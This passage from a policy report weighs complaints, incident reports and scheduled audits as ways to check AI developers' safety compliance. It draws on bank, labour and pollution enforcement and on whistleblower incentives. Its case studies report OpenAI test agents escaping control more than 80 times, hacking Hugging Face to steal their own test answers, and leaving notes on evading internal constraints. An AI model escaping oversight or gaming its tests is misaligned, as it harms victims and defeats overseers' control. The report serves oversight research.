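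No such law restricts AI evaluators from moving to the labs, which want their skills and where they could earn far more. A statute could impose a ban, but one written only into their contracts might not hold up, because California, where METR and Anthropic are both based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job.

METR has some protection that bank examiners lack. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that they give it free access to models, which it uses in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR also publishes its reports, so other researchers can read them and complain if they become too lenient. The New York Fed's deference went largely unnoticed by outsiders partly because its findings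 were secret. But METR depends on staying welcome, because its team, unlike a bank examiner, can't be sure of keeping its place inside a company after offending it.

Alternating between reviewing organizations may work better than rotating individual reviewers. US law has federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often. It found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, but without the alternation their leniency would have been hard to detect. AI companies could have METR and Apollo take turns as lead evaluator, so that a sudden change in the findings after a handover would be a warning about one of them. Companies would probably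 object that this would expose their secrets to more outsiders, and Anthropic already withholds details of its models' architecture from METR for that reason.

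## What each kind of trigger catches and misses

Waiting for complaints works only if people outside a company can tell when it has broken a rule. New York City has mostly relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software since enforcement began in July 2023, and state auditors have reviewed how well that worked. In 2026 a watchdog group, state attorneys general and the European Commission each confronted OpenAI over its safety practices, and those disputes show a lot about what outsiders could and couldn't see.

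### Complaints under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

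The audits measure how often applicants of each race and sex advance. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer breaks the law by skipping the audit, or by failing to publish the summary or notify candidates.

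The city therefore requires a yearly audit but has no routine way to find out whether an employer has commissioned one. The department may investigate on its own initiative but rarely does, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department received very few complaints under the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell Finds Few Companies Disclose AI Influence on Hiring* reported in January 2024 that it had received none in the law's first six months. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also reports "very few" complaints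 but gives no number.

The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt say the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. The department hadn't consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it with such questions.

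All 32 companies had at least published something, but most employers apparently had not. PYMNTS reported that Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had complied. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, much of which relies on automated ranking or AI.

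These figures don't prove that nearly everyone broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and if it doesn't, they owe no audit. The Cornell researchers called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

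### Was it the complaints or the department?

It would be too quick to conclude from New York that complaints don't work, because the department handled them so badly. For a complaint to uncover a breach, someone has to notice the breach and report it, the report has to reach the right office, and the office has to recognise the problem. The overall chance is a product:

*P*(found) = *P*(noticed) × *P*(reported) × *P*(delivered) × *P*(recognised)

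where each chance assumes that the steps before it succeeded.

The Comptroller's findings suggest rough values for delivery and recognition, which were the city's responsibility. One test call in four got through, and the department spotted one problem where there were at least 17. Even if applicants had noticed every faulty audit and phoned about it, only about 1.5% of the faults (1/4 × 1/17) would have come to light. This estimate is probably too low, since a complaint that names the fault makes it easier to find and some of the 17 might not have held up as violations, but no trigger could have worked well with this agency doing the reviews.

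Still, fixing the phone line wouldn't have produced many complaints. If three-quarters of complaints never arrived, the two that did suggest that about eight people tried to complain, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants had little chance of noticing a problem, because a rejected candidate gets only a short email and may not know the software exists if the employer failed to notify her about it.

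By contrast, an outside expert could have seen many of the 17 potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff found them by reviewing audits that employers had published. The department took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outsiders had already done the hard work of finding the documents. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on their own search because the city keeps no public collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

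The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better training and tracking of complaints, but declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases.

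Frontier AI developers are in one respect easier to watch than New York's employers, because journalists, rivals and watchdog groups read whatever OpenAI publishes within hours of its release, and a few of them know its safety framework well. These readers are in the position of the Cornell researchers rather than the rejected applicant.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models at that level from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). About a month after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards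 in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work by itself for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies.

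The Midas Project worked only from published documents. It compared the framework with the safety report and pointed out the gap between them, which outsiders usually couldn't do before these documents became compulsory. It couldn't see the proxy tests or the advice of the internal safety group that approved the release. A compliance reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could check whether staff already read the framework this way when they approved the model, or settled on that reading only after someone noticed the gap. The answer would be strong evidence about whether OpenAI was trying to follow the framework, though it wouldn't settle what the framework means.

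It isn't clear whether the allegation led to anything. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If an official investigated and found that OpenAI was right, neither the Midas Project nor OpenAI's customers would know.

### The attorneys general write to OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach in July got a much faster response. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and thirteen days later the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Altman. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with the frontier safety laws described earlier, did not sign. The letter mentions consumer-protection and data-privacy laws instead of frontier safety laws.

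The attorneys general wrote that they were relying on "public reporting". They drew on OpenAI's own account, news stories and a technical report by Hugging Face, which had counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent. From these sources, they knew that OpenAI had tested the models without its usual safeguards against high-risk hacking, that the agent had escaped through a software flaw, and that it was trying to steal the answers to its own test.

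They also quoted press reports of earlier warning signs. One agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. People familiar with the company's training practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests. Reporters published all this only after the attack. An examiner inside OpenAI could have come across the notes or the disconnected monitors beforehand, though an auditor who visited once a year might easily have missed them.

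The letter told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any past complaints about safeguards in testing. It also asked the company to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama went further on its own three weeks after the letter, when the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

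### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in September. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a subpoena served around the end of that month as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, the state's unfair competition law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53 there. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing endangered the public.

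California wrote SB 53, but its first big lawsuit against an AI developer is not mainly about whether the developer followed its framework. As Goyal and colleagues noted, the breach did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta may also have found it easier to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading than that it broke a vague promise in its framework. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation under the older law, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000, although a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost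 it far more.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. International Business Times UK cautions that nobody has confirmed that each one was a cyberattack, and the office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

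So even an attorney general with a subpoena was asking the public for tips about events inside a company. A subpoena is a legal order, but the recipient can interpret it narrowly or argue over it for months. An auditor in Illinois might meet the same resistance but could at least report it, and the state could treat the failure to complete an audit as a violation.

OpenAI denies being secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports the company has published and says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

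### The European Commission's questions

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about the summer's incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude models that hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

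The Commission sent formal requests for information in October, asking about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission acted on the advice of its expert panel, after a meeting on 9 October. The advice evidently had some influence, though it isn't clear that the panel issued a formal alert.

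By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings, it will do so about five months after the companies first briefed it.

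The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents because it exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply while a model is being tested, but do apply once it gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could test a model recklessly without breaking any European rule, as long as the model didn't get out. A complaint about the testing would then fail even if the evidence was strong.

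### Did the companies report themselves?

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* traces the state's suit to an incident that OpenAI disclosed. All four cases depended to some extent on company disclosures, but it matters who first noticed the problem.

| Case | Who noticed the problem | Company disclosures it relied on | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's allegation | The Midas Project | Safety framework and safety report | Results on public benchmarks |
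| Attorneys general's letter | Hugging Face | July announcement | Hugging Face's report; press reports, some from unnamed insiders |
| California's suit | Hugging Face, for the main attack | July announcement; later reports; count of more than 80 incidents | Findings by other affected organisations |
| European Commission's requests | Hugging Face, for the attack on it | Private briefings by both companies | Advice from the expert panel |

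OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach but did not discover it. The Iowa Attorney General and colleagues say that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible. California's complaint says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a duty to report would not have helped until the victim spoke up. Hugging Face is also unusually well placed to recognise an AI agent at work. A hospital or a small software firm might have mistaken the intrusion for ordinary hacking, or missed it.

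The table makes the evidence look broader than it is. Three of the four cases grew largely out of the same summer's incidents, so the table covers only two separate episodes. It also can't include breaches that left no trace outside the company. Nobody knows how many of those there were, and collecting more public cases wouldn't help to count them.

This record gives a fair amount of support to scheduled reviews. Outsiders learned only what OpenAI chose or was obliged to reveal and what its victim found. OpenAI briefed the Commission about the Hugging Face attack but, according to LawAI, did not report the software packages its agents had uploaded to RubyGems two months earlier. A company that counts its incidents carefully and discloses the total may also regret it. Bonta used OpenAI's own count when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which may discourage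 competitors from disclosing theirs. An auditor who asks every developer the same questions each year doesn't single out the candid ones in this way.

The record also offers support for reviews prompted by complaints or incidents rather than by a schedule. SB 53 requires developers to publish the kind of documents that the Midas Project compared at no cost to the public. The attorneys general responded to OpenAI's announcement within 13 days, whereas an annual audit would come on average six months after an incident, if incidents happen at random times. Legislators could widen the definition of a critical safety incident so that developers have to report breaches like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody died. That seems worth doing whatever one thinks about audits, but somebody would still have to check that the reports were complete.

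In these cases, public triggers also drew a much stronger official response when there was a victim than when non-compliance hadn't yet damaged anyone. The attack on Hugging Face led to subpoenas, a lawsuit and questions from Brussels. The Midas Project's allegation of a broken promise in a safety framework got no visible response from the state, though this is the kind of failure a compliance review is supposed to examine.

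If OpenAI's framework promised continuous monitoring of tests, a compliance auditor reading the logs might have found the disconnected monitors before the attack. Finding the software flaw that let the agent out would have required security testers.

### Random workplace inspections in California

The evidence on inspections is much better in other industries, where regulators have enough sites to run experiments. California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces after complaints and accidents, and has picked others at random from industries with high injury rates. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used the random inspections to measure the effects of inspection.

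The researchers needed random inspections because other inspections give misleading results. An inspection after an accident usually comes during a bad year for the workplace. The next year is likely to be better even if the inspector does nothing, so simply comparing injuries before and after the visit makes inspections look more useful than they are.

The researchers matched each of 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with a similar workplace that it could have picked but didn't. Compared with the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

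The workers at these sites could see many of the hazards themselves, and California lets them complain to the agency confidentially. Random inspections still prevented injuries that complaints had not. This is evidence against the view that insiders will report most of what needs fixing, and AI developers' employees probably have more to lose by complaining than most factory workers.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to audits of AI developers, however. Injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall across a few hundred workplaces. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for their number to show whether audits prevent them. Safety inspectors also apply rules the state has written, such as what kind of guard a saw must have, and can order employers to fix violations. An auditor checking whether an AI developer follows its own framework may have nothing comparable to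 enforce.

The experiment compared a random inspection with no inspection, so it can't show that random inspections work better than inspections that follow a complaint. A later study by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), suggests that choosing sites well matters a lot. It examined a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random among workplaces with high injury rates. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. The researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using past data to predict where inspections would do the most good.

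### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested the regulator's own judgement more directly. The researchers worked with the same pollution regulator as in the auditing experiment, but this time they changed how often its own inspectors visited. For about half of the 960 industrial plants in the sample, they roughly doubled the rate of inspections and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The regulator kept choosing its other inspections as before.

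Doubling the number of inspections had only a small effect on whether plants obeyed the pollution limits. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore get an extra visit and face no serious consequences.

The researchers then built a model of how the regulator picks its targets and estimated it with the experimental data. They concluded that the regulator concentrated its inspections on plants it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The threefold difference depends on the model, since the experiment did not remove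 the regulator's discretion and measure what happened.

This is the best evidence against relying on a uniform schedule, but it doesn't contradict the California result, because a random inspection can be much better than none and still much worse than one aimed at a likely offender. Gujarat's regulator could target inspections because it had signs of which plants were dirty. The researchers thought even this information was poor and that better monitoring would have cut pollution further.

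AI regulators know far less. An attorney general who has never seen a developer's internal records has to choose targets based on what the company publishes, what its victims report and what former employees tell journalists. He or she would probably focus on the developers that disclose most, which are unlikely to be the worst offenders. Regular audits could supply some of the missing information, and after a few years of them a regulator might reasonably start choosing which developers to review.

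The Gujarat experiment seems most useful for deciding what to examine within a company. A reviewer facing 100 commitments would probably do better to examine the monitoring of internal tests closely, given what happened at OpenAI, and to sample the rest at random in case the next failure is in an area nobody suspects. Spending equal time on each commitment would resemble the extra random visits and might mostly turn up late paperwork.

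## Who bears the burden of raising concerns

A regulator that wants to start with the developers most likely to be breaking the rules needs someone to tell it which ones they are. Employees and outsiders can do that, but they spend time and money on it and sometimes lose their careers. Scheduled reviews may well impose a larger burden overall, but it falls on people other than those who would raise concerns.

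### Who carries which part

Someone has to notice a suspected breach, gather enough evidence to persuade an official, and file a report with the right office. They then wait for an answer and may face retaliation, such as losing their job or being ignored by a supplier.

| What starts the review | Noticing | Proof | Filing | Waiting | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's complaint | Employee | Employee | Employee | Employee, often while still working there | Employee |
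| Complaint from a user, business customer or rival | Complainant | Complainant, from outside | Complainant | Complainant | Mainly a customer that depends on the developer |
| Campaign group's complaint or petition | Group | Group, from published documents | Group and its donors | Group | Group, for instance through legal demands |
| Incident report | Developer or victim | Developer | Developer | Victim | Staff who insisted on reporting |
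| Regulator's own decision | Regulator | Regulator and developer | Nobody | The public | Regulator, from politicians |
| Scheduled review | Auditor | Auditor and developer's staff | Nobody | The public, perhaps for a year | Auditor, who may lose the client; staff who speak frankly |
| Resident examiner | Examiner | Examiner and developer's staff | Nobody | The public, for a shorter time | Examiner, if the developer can end the arrangement |

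Taxpayers fund the regulator in every row of the table, unless the state bills developers for the cost. A rival has the money and expertise that a user lacks, but it sees little more of the developer's records than a user does and has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

Complainants can wait a long time. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the complaint led to any direct action.

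When reviews follow a schedule, professional reviewers are responsible for noticing problems, gathering much of the proof and doing all of the filing. A schedule does less to protect employees from retaliation, because an employee who answers an auditor's question truthfully can still anger her boss.

### When is a report worth making?

A person who thinks only about costs and benefits will report a breach if

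*p* × *b* > *c* + *r* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator acts, *b* is what action would be worth to that person, *c* is the cost of filing, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a developer has quietly switched off a safeguard that it promised in its framework. Restoring the safeguard would spare 50 million people an average of $1 each in expected harm, or $50 million in total. If a report has a 20% chance of getting a regulator to act, the report is worth $10 million to society.

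A user who managed to discover the problem would gain 20 cents on average from reporting it. The form takes an hour to fill in, so she doesn't report it, and the other 49,999,999 people face the same choice.

An engineer at the company cares much more. She would pay $20,000 to see the safeguard restored, so a report with a 20% chance of restoring it is worth $4,000 to her. But legal advice and her own time would cost $2,000, and she sees a 10% chance of losing a job and unvested shares worth $1 million to her. Her expected cost is $102,000, so she also stays silent, and society loses a report worth about 100 times that amount.

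Legislators can change each part of this inequality:

- They can pay a reward when a report leads to a penalty, which adds to *b*. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and has paid more than $2 billion since it began. For one violation at California's maximum of $1 million, 30% would be $300,000.
- They can let people report anonymously, which lowers *r*, though the details of a report may give its author away in a small industry.
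- They can oblige the regulator to check the records and reply, which raises *p*. A duty merely to send a reply wouldn't.
- They can give groups a right to petition, so that one organisation adds up many people's small values of *b*.

Suppose anonymity cuts the engineer's risk of retaliation to 1%, and a duty to check the records raises the chance of action to 80%.

| Change | Expected benefit to her | Expected cost to her | Does she report? |
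|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $102,000 | No |
| $300,000 reward | $64,000 | $102,000 | No |
| Anonymity | $4,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Duty to check | $16,000 | $102,000 | No |
| Anonymity and duty to check | $16,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Reward and anonymity | $64,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Reward and duty to check | $256,000 | $102,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, no single reform is enough, but any two are. Different numbers would give different results, and a legislator limited to one reform should probably find out which term is stopping people from raising concerns. If it is fear of losing a job, faster replies won't help much.

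A group whose 100,000 members would each gain $1 from action has $100,000 at stake. If a complaint has a 20% chance of leading to action, it is worth $20,000 to the members together, so it would be worth spending $5,000 on. But each member benefits whether or not she pays her five-cent share, so the group still has to persuade people to fund the complaint.

Rewards also give people a reason to report weak suspicions, and perhaps to go to the regulator when talking to a manager would have fixed the problem. The inequality doesn't include this drawback. Paying only when the regulator proves a breach, as the SEC does, reduces that temptation. Neither California nor Illinois offers rewards for reports under its AI safety law. Illinois puts the penalties it collects into a fund for the attorney general's office.

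### Complaints and violations in American workplaces

Decades of data on American labour law suggest that complaints don't rise in proportion to violations. If everyone were equally reluctant to complain, a workplace with twice as many violations would produce twice as many complaints, and complaints would show a regulator where the problems were.

In 2008, complaints prompted 76% of investigations by the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces overtime and minimum wage rules. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, conservatively estimates that there are about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, based on his 2007 work with Amanda Pyles. The ratio varies enormously between industries, which is a worse problem for a regulator than the low average rate of complaints. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S.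 Workplace Policies*, which covers both wage and safety law, found that compliance explains only a relatively small part of the differences in complaint rates.

In a newer survey, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) asked retail and food-service workers about violations and found that 38% had experienced one. Of those workers, 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4% complained to a state or federal agency. Out of 1,000 retail and food-service workers, about 380 experience a violation, 100 complain to anyone and five go to a government agency.

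Fear accounts for part of the gap. According to The Regulatory Review, more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions because their employer might retaliate. Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 980 workers at 98 of California's largest service-sector firms. In *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, they observe that the people in the worst conditions are often the most afraid to use their rights. So a workplace with no complaints may be following the law, or its staff may be too afraid to complain.

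People who file complaints also can't be sure that the agency will act on them. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* found that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints from 2014 to 2019. The rate varied widely by region, and the department didn't systematically record its reasons.

Weil proposed sorting industries by both complaints and estimated violations. A complaint from an industry with many violations but few complaints would get a thorough investigation, because many similar violations there probably go unreported. A complaint from an industry with few violations would get a less thorough one. According to The Regulatory Review, law professor Daiquiri Steele goes further and wants regular, proactive compliance checks to replace much of the current reliance on complaints.

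Complaints are still useful. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* found that deterring workers from complaining made workplaces less safe. Employers evidently behave better when they think someone might report them, even if few people do.

AI researchers are richer than fast-food workers and can more easily find a lawyer or another job, so they may be more willing to complain. But staff at a developer that encourages open argument might still file several complaints a year, while staff at a secretive developer with worse habits file none. A regulator that relied on complaints would then review the wrong company.

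### Fallen trees in New York

People under-report problems even when nobody could retaliate. New York residents, for example, can call a city line to report a fallen tree, which the city usually owns. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who call.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use repeat reports to tell these apart. The first call shows that the tree is down. The researchers then count further calls about the same tree until the city inspects it or a set time runs out. The reporting rate is the number of repeat calls divided by the number of days in that period. If calls arrive at a steady rate, the average delay before the first call is one divided by that rate.

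A city might watch fallen trees for a total of 1,000 days in each of two neighbourhoods. If it receives 300 repeat calls from the first, or 0.3 a day, that implies a tree lies there for about 3.3 days before anyone calls. Receiving 100 from the second would imply ten days.

Liu and colleagues studied more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. They found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, even when the problems were similar. In New York, denser, richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods reported faster. The researchers checked their method using storms, because they knew roughly when the trees had come down.

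They also found that residents reported hazardous problems much faster than minor ones, which is a point in favour of complaints. But anyone can see a tree blocking a road, while only a few engineers can tell that a test server is unmonitored.

An AI regulator could also use repeat reports as a cruder guide to how many breaches it is missing. If several people independently report each breach it hears about, it is probably hearing about most of them, but if only one person reports each breach, there are probably others that nobody reported. The regulator would need a good number of reports before it could rely much on this, and it may never get them.

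### Do campaign groups fill the gap?

In a separate paper on workplace rights, Weil argues that workers need an agent, such as a union, to solve the public goods problem, which is that everyone gains from a complaint but only one person bears the burden of making it. The agent also has to make it easier for individuals to use their rights, especially by protecting them from their employer.

Unions seem to both help workers raise concerns and protect them from being fired for it. Weil, Costa and Schneider found that union members complained to the government roughly eight times as often as other workers, though workplaces with unions may differ in other ways. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so campaign groups are the nearest substitute. These groups can do the work that individuals won't, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's safety report, but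 they can't stop a company from firing the person who tipped them off.

Groups also choose what to work on. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs, for example, sued over AI development itself rather than over compliance. Weil warns of tension and mistrust when agencies work with advocates whose goals don't fully match their own, and adds that advocates, like agencies, have limited resources. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill that became California's AI safety law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These groups know the law well, but they would naturally look first for the breaches they had in mind when they campaigned for it.

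Funding also limits their choices. One of the largest funders of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Whenever a group it supports complained about OpenAI, OpenAI could point to that investment, and the group would have to spend time answering. The investment doesn't show that these groups go easy on Anthropic.

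The groups can also face something like retaliation. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It asked about their funding and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The head of the Midas Project said his group then had trouble getting insurance. A large organisation with its own lawyers could cope with this, but a group with a few staff might decide not to criticise the same company again.

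Campaign groups probably correct part of the skew in what customers report, but only for breaches that show up in published documents, and only at the companies they choose to watch.

### The employees who see the most

An AI developer's staff can read the logs and know which tests were delayed, but they also have more to lose than almost anyone else who might complain.

Employees of AI developers are usually paid partly in company shares. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if the suit succeeded. He signed anyway, so conscience evidently contributes to *b*.

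Owning shares in the developer can reduce an employee's benefit from reporting. The engineer in the example would pay $20,000 to see the safeguard restored. If she also owns $2 million of shares and they fall by 1% when the regulator acts, she loses $20,000, and her net benefit is zero. Raising the chance of action to 80% then gives her no more reason to report, because she gains nothing overall if the regulator acts. Anonymity and a duty to check would no longer persuade her to report, but a reward combined with either of them still would.

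An employee with concerns may also have signed an agreement not to disparage the company. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign one. AIWI reports that after a public outcry OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former staff from them. Anthropic removed similar terms and said it would not enforce existing ones against people raising safety concerns. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that both companies have since revised their whistleblower policies.

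Some employees say companies punished them for raising concerns internally. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting the safety of its Grok chatbot. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. California's new protections for AI staff took effect more than three months after the firing.

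### What whistleblower laws offer them

California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It protects other employees only when they report a violation.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone in information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. This uncertainty matters less for compliance reviews than for warnings about danger, because LawAI reads California's older whistleblower law as protecting any employee who reports a violation, such as an engineer who reports that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework.

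The remedies are fairly strong. Under the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who sues wins if she shows that her report probably contributed to the retaliation, unless the developer proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case goes on, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from raising concerns. These rules and the right to recover lawyers' fees reduce *L* in the inequality. The state's fine does little, since LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation.

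Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Directors and officers see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also had "reasonable cause" to believe it. An employee who meets only the first standard may therefore have no claim under this law if the company identifies her and retaliates, and LawAI thinks companies could often identify the person who reported.

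California's law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire contractors to test models. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors' protection among the bill's amendments.

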